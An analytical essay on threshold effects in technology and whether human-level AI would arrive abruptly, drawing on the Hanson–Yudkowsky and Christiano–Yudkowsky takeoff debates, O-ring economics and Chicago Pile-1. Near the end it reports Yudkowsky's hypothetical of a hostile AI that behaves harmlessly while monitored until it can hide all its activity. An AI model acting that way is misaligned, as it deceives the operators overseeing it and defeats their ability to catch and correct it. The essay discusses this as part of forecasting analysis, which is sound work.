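# Threshold effects in technology, and whether human-level AI would arrive abruptly

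## Technologies that improve gradually and technologies that work only when complete

Technologies differ in how much an unfinished or inferior version is worth. A computer that runs ten per cent slower than the best on the market still does nearly everything its owner wants, and people have bought and used computers at every stage of their improvement. A bridge that is one span short of the far bank carries no traffic, even if its builders have poured nine-tenths of the concrete.

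The difference matters because people adapt to a technology largely by living with its early versions. If those versions are of little use, society may have to adapt to the finished technology all at once. In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, began debating whether machines as capable as people would arrive that suddenly, and others have continued the debate.

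A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, made from a scan in enough detail that it behaves as that brain would. To build one, engineers would need good scans, an accurate model of how brain cells work and enough computing power to run the result, but perhaps no general theory of intelligence. Human-level AI is a broader term for any machine system, however it is built, that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. AI could matter a great deal before it reaches that level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a system becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, whether or not it matches the rest.

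### The value curve

A value curve plots the usefulness of a technology against how good or complete it is. On a steady curve, each improvement adds about as much as the last. For example, a torch battery with a tenth more capacity gives a tenth more light. An accelerating curve gets steeper. A translation program that moves from 80 to 90 per cent correct sentences halves its user's corrections, and moving from 90 to 95 per cent halves them again for half the improvement, though even the worst of these programs has some use. A step curve is almost flat near zero, then climbs almost vertically and levels off. The bridge has a step curve, and boats have one for some purposes. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one of them can reach the next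 island.

A threshold effect occurs when a small improvement in a technology makes it much more useful, because versions below that point are worth little. The standard physical illustration is a nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and the reaction grows only if, on average, more than one of those splits another atom. This average is called the multiplication factor. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, about 43 remain after a thousand generations when the factor is 0.99, and about 21 billion when it is 1.01. The factor rises smoothly as someone adds uranium, and nothing new happens inside the atoms when it passes 1.

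A value curve, V(q), shows how useful a technology is at each level of quality q. If q(t) is its quality at time t, its usefulness rises at the rate V′(q) × q′(t), the slope of the value curve multiplied by the speed of technical progress. Usefulness can therefore rise suddenly either because engineers make a large advance at once or because they progress at their usual pace across a steep stretch of the curve.

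Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on a later round of the dispute, gives a good example of gradual improvement. An AI has an effective IQ that starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Tripling an IQ doesn't really mean anything, but the example still shows how a steady trend can lead to a year that surprises everyone except people who already knew which quantity to plot.

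### Leaving the trend, moving fast and arriving abruptly

Forecasters often treat three questions about a technology as one: whether progress departs from its past trend, how fast progress is, and whether worse but still useful versions come first.

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure far above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600, and five years later a new device brings it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

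Whether a technology's progress looks discontinuous can depend on the measure used. Atomic bombs put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though it describes the evidence as weak.

The method also excludes the very beginning of a technology. The first scooter of a given brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which by that measure is infinitely many years of progress, but we learn little from it. However, a machine with no useful predecessor is a similar case. AI Impacts replies that if the new technology were important, some broader measure that people already cared about would jump too, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for most inventions, but forecasters would still have to find the broader measure in time.

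The main concern here is abrupt arrival, where no useful, slightly worse versions of a technology exist in the years before it. Whether an arrival is abrupt doesn't depend on whether progress is fast or follows the past trend. If a crew adds one span a year to a ten-span bridge, the work is slow and stays on schedule, but the arrival is abrupt because nobody can cross until the tenth year.

A technology can also improve quickly while being useful at every stage. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an economic model of AI development in which this happens. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains it, Davidson's central forecast allows about three years between AI able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. The blog compares this to the face of Mount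 Everest, where points a millimetre apart differ little in height but which nobody would want to ski down. The model's inputs are educated guesses at best, so the three-year figure is not very reliable, but it does show that progress can be uncomfortably fast without any sudden jumps.

The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world, and people long called Davidson's sort of picture "slow" even though its takeoff lasts only three years. If the finishing date is held fixed, a world with useful early systems also changes sooner than one in which AI arrives abruptly, because it has more capable AI at every date before the finish.

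The words "continuous" and "discontinuous" have also caused confusion between AI companies and their critics. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, to arrive in a "discontinuous" moment when toy systems turned into world-changing ones. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and it thinks that in this "continuous" world developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before. On the same page, OpenAI predicts that the future world will differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation will start within a few years. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works, objected in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that "continuous" ordinarily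 means on trend, not slow, and that an upheaval can be predictable without being manageable.

The objection weakens part of OpenAI's case, because a company that expects centuries of change in a few years cannot also count on having plenty of time to adjust. But OpenAI's phrase about increasing usefulness is more about early versions than trend lines, and engineers can learn from a weaker system even when a stronger one will soon follow. How much they can learn depends on how soon the stronger one arrives.

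### What useful early versions provide

The most obvious benefit of gradual improvement is warning. People who use a weak system, or lose work to one, have reason to ask what a stronger one would do. If AI improves gradually, Astral Codex Ten argues, it will become obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation gets out of hand. If it arrives abruptly, conventional wisdom may still be that it is thirty years away the day before it arrives. An unfinished project can also give warning before it is useful, as a half-built bridge does, when outsiders can see it and know how much remains to be built. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody knows where its thresholds lie.

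Rapid growth can leave little warning even where there is no threshold. One comparison is with bacteria that double every hour: the colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours. Secrecy can also reduce the warning. In a 2008 exchange included in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson remarked that if an AI took two years to become overwhelmingly powerful and was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

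Early versions also give engineers practice. They learn how a system fails while its failures are still small, and they test their remedies on a real system. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing successively stronger models, and said it hoped to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Earlier, when it expected AI progress to be discontinuous, the company had held back GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for fear of malicious uses, which was more caution than such a modest system warranted. If AI arrives abruptly, developers have to prepare their safety methods in advance and trust them on first use. Even with practice, a lesson from a weak system may not hold for a strong one, and OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive.

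Income also affects who ends up with the technology. Sales of one product fund the next. A successful product also shows competitors that the technology is feasible, helps them attract investors and gives them something to study, so several firms are likely to be close together when a powerful version appears. At an in-person debate held privately in 2011, an audience member put roughly this point to Yudkowsky, suggesting that developers have economic and social reasons to release partial results and imperfect products. Yudkowsky, who pictured a small team with an AI in a basement, joked that the basement would have no windows. A technology that earns nothing until it is finished does favour that kind of team, or at least one with very patient backers, and the first to finish may have no near rival.

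Competition among AI developers is less clearly good than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten points out that with many competing companies and governments, nobody would control the outcome, whereas a single wise developer could take every precaution without having to persuade anyone. Most people would not want to rely on that developer being wise.

Finally, a gradual course leaves time to change laws and jobs. Legislators can write rules for products they have seen, and workers can move out of some tasks while machines are still bad at others. In 2023, OpenAI listed these adjustments among the advantages of a gradual transition, along with the chance for people to work out what they want while the stakes are relatively low. Of the four benefits, this one depends most on how long the transition takes. Three years of improving systems might teach engineers a great deal but still be too short to pass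 one major law. Having early versions also doesn't ensure that people use the time well. Pachocki, writing when AI systems were already a growing part of the economy, worried that no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

### How the question arose

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange, on a blog the two men then shared, by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. The company would improve a set of tools, use them to make even better tools, and keep the gains to itself until it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

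Hanson's real-life test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up the making of better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had so large a head start on such a general technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to improve in the same way, through many small gains that leak from one group to another, with no group getting far enough ahead to take over the world.

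Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He argued that Engelbart's tools had left the human brain unchanged, and the brain still did most of the thinking, whereas an AI that could rewrite itself would be improving the system that makes the improvements. He expected the resulting growth curve to be flat below a certain threshold and to go "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise, above it. In 2011 he added that he expected one project to cross the threshold for intelligence much as the ancestors of humans had.

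Hanson summed up the claim as a single AI growing from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week, a rise in capability of perhaps twenty powers of ten. Yudkowsky rejected that timetable. He imagined that bringing an AI to the critical point would take some years of work, and said his argument would still hold if the rise then took two years. Hanson agreed that growth could be very quick once capable machines arrived. They disagreed mainly about whether the gains would be spread across the world or start in one place, which depended on whether intelligence comes from many small causes or a few large ones. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which he said is a good city because of thousands of particular things in it, so a city in the desert with a better street plan would attract few residents. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, whose design either works or does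 not.

At the 2011 debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street, votes for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 to 32 and votes for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33, while the number of undecided voters grew. Hanson conceded during the debate that brain emulation could have the sharp threshold he doubted in other cases. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, although Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

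## Why a nearly complete version can be worth little

A bridge with nine of its ten spans is worthless because no one can cross it. In most machines, it is harder to see why a nearly complete version falls short. At least five different mechanisms can create a steep stretch in the value curve. We should distinguish them because each weakens under different conditions, and because some apparent jumps in value turn out to be gradual when calculated.

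### Every part must work

In the 2011 debate reproduced in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky described what he calls the "one wrong number" curve. Someone who dials 90 per cent of his phone number correctly still does not reach him. According to the Issawiki entry *One wrong number problem*, he has also used the analogy for a list of human values that is almost right.

For a single call the number is either right or wrong. But callers make mistakes at some rate, and the rate can improve. If a caller gets each of ten digits right nine times in ten, all ten will be right on about 35 per cent of calls. More generally, if a product has n necessary parts, and each fails independently with probability e, the chance that the whole product works is

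(1 − e)^n ≈ exp(−ne).

The quantity ne is the average number of faults per product. With 1,000 parts, almost no products work at an error rate of 1 per cent, 37 per cent work at 0.1 per cent, and 90 per cent work at 0.01 per cent. Suppose engineers start at 1 per cent and halve the error rate every year:

| Year | Error rate per part | Products that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
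| 2 | 0.25% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.125% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.063% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.031% | 73% |
| 6 | 0.016% | 86% |
| 7 | 0.008% | 92% |

The change is less abrupt than the phone number example suggests. Ten per cent of products work when ne is about 2.3, and 90 per cent work when ne is about 0.105. To go from 10 to 90 per cent, engineers must cut the error rate by a factor of 22, which takes about 4.5 halvings. That factor is the same for a machine with a million parts as for one with a thousand, but the larger machine's error rate must first be halved about ten more times to reach the 10 per cent point.

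The climb looks abrupt on a chart of accuracy because, for 1,000 parts, it happens between 99.77 and 99.99 per cent of parts correct. How long it takes depends on how fast errors fall. If they halve every year, the climb takes four and a half years, and people have time to see it. If they halve every quarter, it takes about 13 months. So the need for every part to work makes an arrival abrupt only when errors fall fast, or when one discovery removes most of them at once.

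A success rate of 10 per cent may also be worth something. If the maker can test each product and throw away the failures, each working one costs about ten times as much as it would with no failures, which is expensive but perhaps not prohibitive. The clumsy caller can redial, and will get through on the third attempt or so. But nobody can discard the failures of a crewed spacecraft, so even a 90 per cent success rate would be poor. Reaching 99 per cent takes about 3.4 more halvings.

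The formula assumes that faults are independent. If they cluster, more products have none. Suppose 1 per cent of all parts are bad, but they all came from one supplier's bad batch and ended up in one product out of ten. Then nine products in ten work, compared with about four in 100,000 if the faults were independent.

Builders can also protect finished work by assembling it in stable units. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so he loses only a few steps of work when he is interrupted. If the phone interrupts 1 per cent of steps, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts,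 while Hora finishes about nine in ten of the units he starts.

Simon concluded that Hora would be about 4,000 times as productive as Tempus, but *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996) corrected his arithmetic. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora 1,174, a ratio of 1,973. If the interruption rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the same method gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora. That change makes Tempus over a thousand times more productive but Hora only about 5 per cent more. Tempus therefore faces a threshold that Hora does not, although both make the same watch.

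Hora saves labour by building his watches from stable subassemblies, but nobody can tell the time with a single subassembly. Subassemblies make a complex thing easier to finish without making it useful before it is finished. An unfinished thing is useful only if its parts have uses of their own, as a phone's battery and camera do.

### Tolerance of faults

Few real machines need every part. One might expect this to flatten the value curve, but in one common case it does the opposite.

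Suppose a product works as long as at least 950 of its 1,000 parts do. At an error rate of 6 per cent, the average product has 60 faults, and only about 10 per cent of products have 50 or fewer. At 4 per cent, the average is 40, and about 95 per cent of products work. The error rate has fallen by only a third, which takes seven months if errors halve every year and less than two months if they halve every quarter.

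When every part had to work, a 10 per cent success rate required an error rate of 0.23 per cent. Tolerating some faults therefore brings the threshold forward by almost five halvings of the error rate. It also shortens the rise in the success rate from several years to several months, because the number of faults in a large product seldom strays far from its average. Here the typical deviation is about seven, so the success rate goes from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent as the average falls from well above 50 to well below it.

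The number of parts now matters too. With 10,000 parts and a limit of 500 faults, the success rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the error rate per part falls from about 5.3 to 4.7 per cent. Someone who checks only whether the finished products work will see repeated failures and then, quite suddenly, success, while an engineer who counts the faults in each product will see the number fall steadily and have a fair idea of when the products will start to work.

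A street with 1,000 lamps also tolerates faults, but it has no threshold. With 6 per cent of the lamps broken it gives 94 per cent of its light, and with 4 per cent broken, 96 per cent. A product has a threshold when it works on one side of a fixed limit and doesn't work on the other.

Such a limit produces a gentler curve when users differ. If one customer needs 950 good parts, another 900 and another 800, sales begin early and grow as quality improves. Variation between products has a similar effect, since the best units in a bad batch may pass. Repair can also make the curve gentler. If a technician can find and replace faulty parts, a product with 60 faults needs ten repairs, and its value falls only by the cost of those repairs.

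### Quality that multiplies along a chain

Economists have a well-known theory of production in which one weak task can spoil the work of all the others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His formula for expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B.

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker for each, and k is the amount of capital, such as machinery. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the quality of work on one task, measured as the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after the task. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that the worker lowers the value of every one by 5%. The theory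 therefore covers minor defects, such as flaws in a shirt that sells at half price, as well as total failures, such as a shuttle explosion.

With ten tasks and fixed capital, output is 60 per cent of its maximum if every q is 0.95, and 90 per cent if every q is 0.99. An improvement of about 4 per cent in each task therefore raises output by half. In Kremer's example, if the quality of work halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75 per cent however good everyone else is.

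The benefit of improving one task depends on the quality of all the others. Suppose nine tasks have a q of 0.5. Raising the tenth from 0.5 to 1 lifts output from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of its maximum, a barely noticeable gain. If the nine have a q of 0.99, the same improvement lifts output from 46 to 91 per cent. A technology can therefore seem stuck for years while most of its components improve, until someone fixes the last bad one and output jumps.

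It is less certain how many industries work like this. Kremer showed that the theory fits a range of facts, including the enormous income differences between countries, but he accepted that each fact might have other causes. He also noted that a weak part might reduce the value of the whole by less than the theory assumes, and he expected this to vary between industries.

One remedy is to check the work before the most skilled person adds to it. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare a canvas and another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. This saved Rembrandt's time, though a spoiled canvas was still lost. Another remedy is a backup, such as a second pilot. If each of ten tasks has a q of 0.95, meaning one total failure in twenty, giving each task an independent backup of the same quality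 raises expected output from about 60 to about 97.5 per cent of the maximum.

A more powerful remedy is to make something simpler. One of Kremer's examples is a manufacturer that can build a basic video player for $150 or a machine with many more features for $800. In his model a firm picks the number of tasks at which

−log q = B′(n)/B(n),

where B(n) is now the value per task of a product with n tasks and no mistakes, and B′(n) is the rate at which that value rises as the product becomes more complex. Suppose, for illustration, that B(n) grows with the square root of n. The best number of tasks is then about 1/(2e), where e is the error rate per task. Firms make products with about 5 tasks when the error rate is 10 per cent, 50 when it is 1 per cent and 500 when it is 0.1 per cent. The finished product keeps about 61 per cent of its maximum value throughout, and the value of each worker's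 output rises smoothly as errors fall.

The threshold is gone, though any product with a fixed number of tasks still has one. Such thresholds are specific to a particular job, and they matter when people want that job done and have no use for an easier one.

The same multiplication applies when AI does work in several steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm that can hand some steps of a job to AI. If AI does several steps in a row and a worker checks only the final output, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, and the worker has to restart the whole run after a failure. If the worker checks every step, only the failed step has to be redone, but the checks take time.

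In one of their examples, a job has two steps. One is hard for AI and takes a person 6 units of time, and the other is easy for AI and takes a person 8. AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 14 units. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it, and the time falls gradually to about 10.3. Above 0.92, AI does both steps with one check at the end, and the time falls to 4 as quality approaches 1. The last 0.08 of improvement saves about 6.3 units, compared with about 3.7 for the 0.42 before it.

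Even so, the firm's costs do not jump at 0.92. The firm switches there because the two arrangements cost the same at that point, so the cost curve changes slope but has no gap. The switch does, however, suddenly change who does the hard step. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where people can shift their time to the tasks machines leave them. Firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. A worker might well find this abrupt, although an economist who looked only at costs would see them fall steadily.

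### A minimum on one dimension

Some qualities of a product add no value until another quality reaches a minimum. A comfortable cabin is no help on an ocean crossing if the aeroplane lacks the range. In the simplest case, a product is worth nothing while quality x is below some minimum m, and above it the product's worth depends on quality y. Engineers may improve y for years before anyone benefits, and users get all of that improvement at once when x passes m.

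AI Impacts illustrates this with self-driving cars. By the time such a car is safe enough in every circumstance to go on the road, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists could suddenly become safer. The group doubts that the effect is common, because a new machine seldom has to replace a person all at once. For example, drivers had used computers to find their way for years, so the first self-driving cars brought no sudden improvement in navigation.

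A person can make up for what a machine can't do only if that part of the work can be separated from the rest. If a computer reacts quickly but drives unsafely, a human driver can get a little of the benefit of its fast reactions through automatic emergency braking, but most of it has to wait until the computer can steer. AI Impacts uses this example but goes too far in saying that the computer's speed can't help a human driver.

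The group also has an economic argument against sudden jumps in value. Suppose a gun that fires bullets at 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one just below that speed, and existing guns manage only 100 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to make the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much. The first buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money might not jump even though speed did.

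This is a good reason to expect effort to concentrate just below a known threshold, but it applies only if manufacturers know that the threshold is at 500 and can reach it by spending more. The argument is also about value for money, so an army that badly needs the faster gun and can afford it still gets the whole advantage on the day it takes delivery. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

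When different uses require different minimum levels of performance, value rises more gradually from the start. A boat that must reach the next island is of little use until it has the range to get there, but if there are islands at every distance, each improvement in range brings another within reach.

### Processes that sustain themselves

A nuclear chain reaction follows the same arithmetic as the product with 1,000 necessary parts. At a multiplication factor of 0.99, the share of neutrons left after 1,000 generations is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, the same as the share of products that work at an error rate of 1 per cent. But unlike the chance that a part works, the multiplication factor can exceed 1, and the reaction then grows until something stops it.

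In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team took a reaction past that point for the first time, in a pile of graphite and uranium on a Chicago squash court. As Yudkowsky retells it in Hanson and Yudkowsky, the physicists drew out the last control rod in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off at each stage until the final one, when it kept rising because the factor had reached 1.0006. He remarks that anyone who expected 57 layers of the pile to behave much like 56 would have had a nasty surprise.

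Fermi was not surprised, because the pile's activity had shown that the critical point was near. Even below a factor of 1, a reaction amplifies any steady supply of neutrons by 1/(1 − factor), which is 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes how the builders measured the activity as they added layers. They plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical point, and extended the line to predict which layer would make the pile critical.

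The team knew from theory that a threshold existed, but they had to measure the pile as it grew to find out where it was, because the earlier estimates were off. The pile reached its critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimate required.

Growth past the threshold can also be slow. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the activity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes before Fermi shut the pile down. At a factor of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. The average was that long because a small share of the neutrons emerge only after a delay, and at that factor the reaction could not grow without them. The pile also had a second, slightly higher threshold. If Fermi had raised the factor by another 0.65 per cent, the reaction would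 have grown on the prompt neutrons alone, far too fast for anyone to control.

Several things can slow or limit a self-sustaining process. Each round may take a long time, as when a factory needs years to build another factory. Each round may also trigger less further activity as the process uses up its fuel or its customers. Or someone may control the process, as Fermi controlled a nuclear chain reaction with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. AI Impacts observes that feedback loops like these are common and very rarely move fast enough or far enough to dominate everything around them. Whether AI research could be an exception depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

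### How to tell whether a technology has a threshold

A forecaster who wants to know whether a technology will be useless until it is nearly complete, and then suddenly useful, can ask:

1. **What could someone do with a version that is 90 per cent finished?** If the parts have buyers of their own, or the whole thing works badly rather than not at all, the value curve slopes.
2. **What does a failure cost?** A user who can spot a failure and cheaply try again can live with a low success rate.
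3. **Is there a fixed limit, and is it the same for everyone?** A single limit makes a cliff, and many different limits make a hill.
4. **Can a person or an older machine supply what is missing?** A ferry across the last gap would have given the ten-span bridge some traffic in its ninth year.
5. **Does anyone want an easier version of the product?** If so, makers can start there and add complexity as their errors fall.
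6. **Does the technology help to produce more of itself?** If it does, the forecaster needs to know whether each round more than replaces the last, how long a round takes and what would stop the growth.
7. **How fast is the weakest component improving?** A 22-fold fall in errors could take a decade or a year.
8. **Can anyone measure how far away the threshold is?** Counting faults or neutrons gives warning that counting finished products does not, but only to people who know what to count and have access to the work.

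## Whether a slightly worse version usually comes first

Nobody can answer most of those eight questions about a machine that does not exist yet, but a forecaster can look at how new technologies have usually arrived. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, relied on the generalisation that by the time anyone works out how to make a thing, somebody has usually made a slightly worse version of it. If this holds for AI, human-level machines will appear in a world that weaker machines have already changed a great deal.

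### The argument and its test

Christiano's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Many people will be trying to build very powerful AI.
2. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. It may be slower, more expensive or less reliable.
3. An AI slightly worse than a very powerful one would be almost as useful. The economy would grow almost as fast, and armies would gain almost as much from it.
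4. So somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and it will transform the world before the better one exists.

The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse AI, which should have its own slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to machines too weak to matter. If each version is almost as useful as the next, usefulness rises in small steps.

A threshold effect makes the third claim false. If a river takes ten spans to cross, a nine-span bridge is easier to build than a ten-span one, and many people may be trying to get across, but the shorter bridge is useless to them. Christiano's claims about effort and difficulty can both be true of a technology that is worthless until someone completes it.

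The worse version also has to come early enough to matter. Suppose a technology has quality q* when complete and improves at a rate q′. A version that falls short by δ arrives about δ/q′ earlier, and its usefulness is V(q* − δ). For people to get years of experience with a useful early version, V(q* − δ) must be a good fraction of V(q*) even when δ/q′ is several years. The product that tolerates 50 faults in 1,000 parts does poorly by this standard, because only months may separate a version that seldom works from one that nearly always does.

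Christiano expressed his view as a prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and within eight years before it doubles within two. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Christiano's one in three chance of a fast takeoff is his estimate that the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it. He gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the more extreme course of events that Yudkowsky expects.

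World output has apparently broken this pattern before, though over much longer periods. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists two occasions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years after 10,000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Estimates for such remote times are very rough. The pattern has held since 3000 BC, including through the Industrial Revolution, so a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would be very unusual but not quite unprecedented.

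### Early versions that change little

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat in September 2021, and the two then argued directly. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), shows where they differ.

Yudkowsky accepted that people can always find precursors to an invention if they look hard enough, but he denied that those precursors must have had much effect. He argued that an AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might not have 95 per cent of the finished one's ability, and that even if it did, it might not have 95 per cent of the impact. He said that nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

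These two examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Customers and investors in such markets tend to choose the leader, so a rival that is nearly as good can end up with a tiny share. An earlier online shop might have served its customers well and still be worth a thousandth as much as Amazon.

Yudkowsky's example of the Wright brothers is better. They built prototypes before the Flyer of 1903, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. The threshold here is real, because an aeroplane either gets off the ground or does not. But the Flyer was nearly useless as transport. Early aeroplanes travelled only hundreds of feet, and designers needed years to make them useful. So the first flight supports Yudkowsky about the technical step and Christiano about the effect on the world.

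Yudkowsky's point about timing is harder to answer. Christiano had written that a merely very powerful AI would come before an incredibly powerful one. Yudkowsky replied that a nearly critical nuclear pile also came before the first critical one, by an hour. The four steps above don't establish whether the worse version comes a decade or an afternoon before the better one.

Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in any given field until its output matched that of people. He thought it would take something like a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful. He argued that a new process overtakes an old one when the two are about equally fast, so there was no reason to expect AI to overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

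Yudkowsky asked what to plot on such a graph. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve for a fixed amount of money. Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be worth measuring but doubted that it tracked anything important. Christiano's method is therefore reasonable, but its result depends on someone choosing the right measure in advance.

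Obstacles outside a technology can also create thresholds. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of vaccines. He said scientists could already design one in a day and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would help very little. He expected weak AI systems to keep running into such obstacles until one was powerful enough to get around them. In his main forecast, economic growth stays at about 5 per cent a year, and then everybody dies within seconds.

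If he is right about the obstacles, Christiano's prediction about output could fail even though worse versions do come first. Suppose regulators keep capable systems out of hospitals and off the roads for ten years. Growth would barely change, even though the systems existed and anyone could study them. World output is therefore a poor measure of whether useful predecessors exist, though a better one of whether people have been able to use them.

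Yudkowsky gave another example, in which operators are watching an AI with hostile aims. If the AI can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, the operators would catch it, so it has reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. Until then, they might be unable to tell it from a harmless AI. If an AI had such aims and understood its position, a small gain in its skill at concealment would therefore make a large difference to its behaviour.

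His most general complaint was about the burden of proof. In his reading, Christiano assumed smooth progress by default, found each argument for a jump inconclusive, and so returned to his default. Someone else could write the same essay in reverse, starting from sudden progress. This is a fair criticism of the argument's form, but whether gradual progress deserves to be the default is a question about history.

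Christiano qualified his claim. He said large improvements are easier in fields where nobody has spent much money, but he expected so much investment in powerful AI that a newcomer would have to outdo an industry that had spent trillions of dollars. He also said he would not have much confidence in his forecast if AI had radically changed the world by 2025, because some of the forecast's important assumptions would have been wrong.

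### Paying for an early version

Heavy investment could produce a useful version earlier, even where there is a threshold. The fast but very expensive gun that AI Impacts imagined is the slightly worse version in Christiano's terms, and it is worse only in price.

If investment usually works this way, there should be a period before each such invention when people know about it, work out the cost and decide that it is not yet worth paying. Nuclear weapons fit this account in that they brought no clear jump in destruction per dollar, but they had no such period. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* explains that a few years before the first bombs, even physicists did not generally think such weapons were possible, so nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it was worth a significant share of national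 output.

Physicists therefore seem to have discovered the possibility after it was already worth paying for, as AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes. If so, investors were not the reason that there was no jump in value, and luck may be part of the explanation. The first bomb might have been a bargain if physicists had discovered fission thirty years later, when industry could perhaps have enriched uranium much more cheaply.

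Some inventions come late because hardly anyone is looking for them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave examples in *Foom and doom 1* (2025), an essay that reopened the dispute, such as Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat, whose thickest part is closer to where the player usually hits the ball. Manufacturers had wheels and suitcases long before they combined them. Byrnes concedes that such delays are rather rare among technologies that could make enormous profits.

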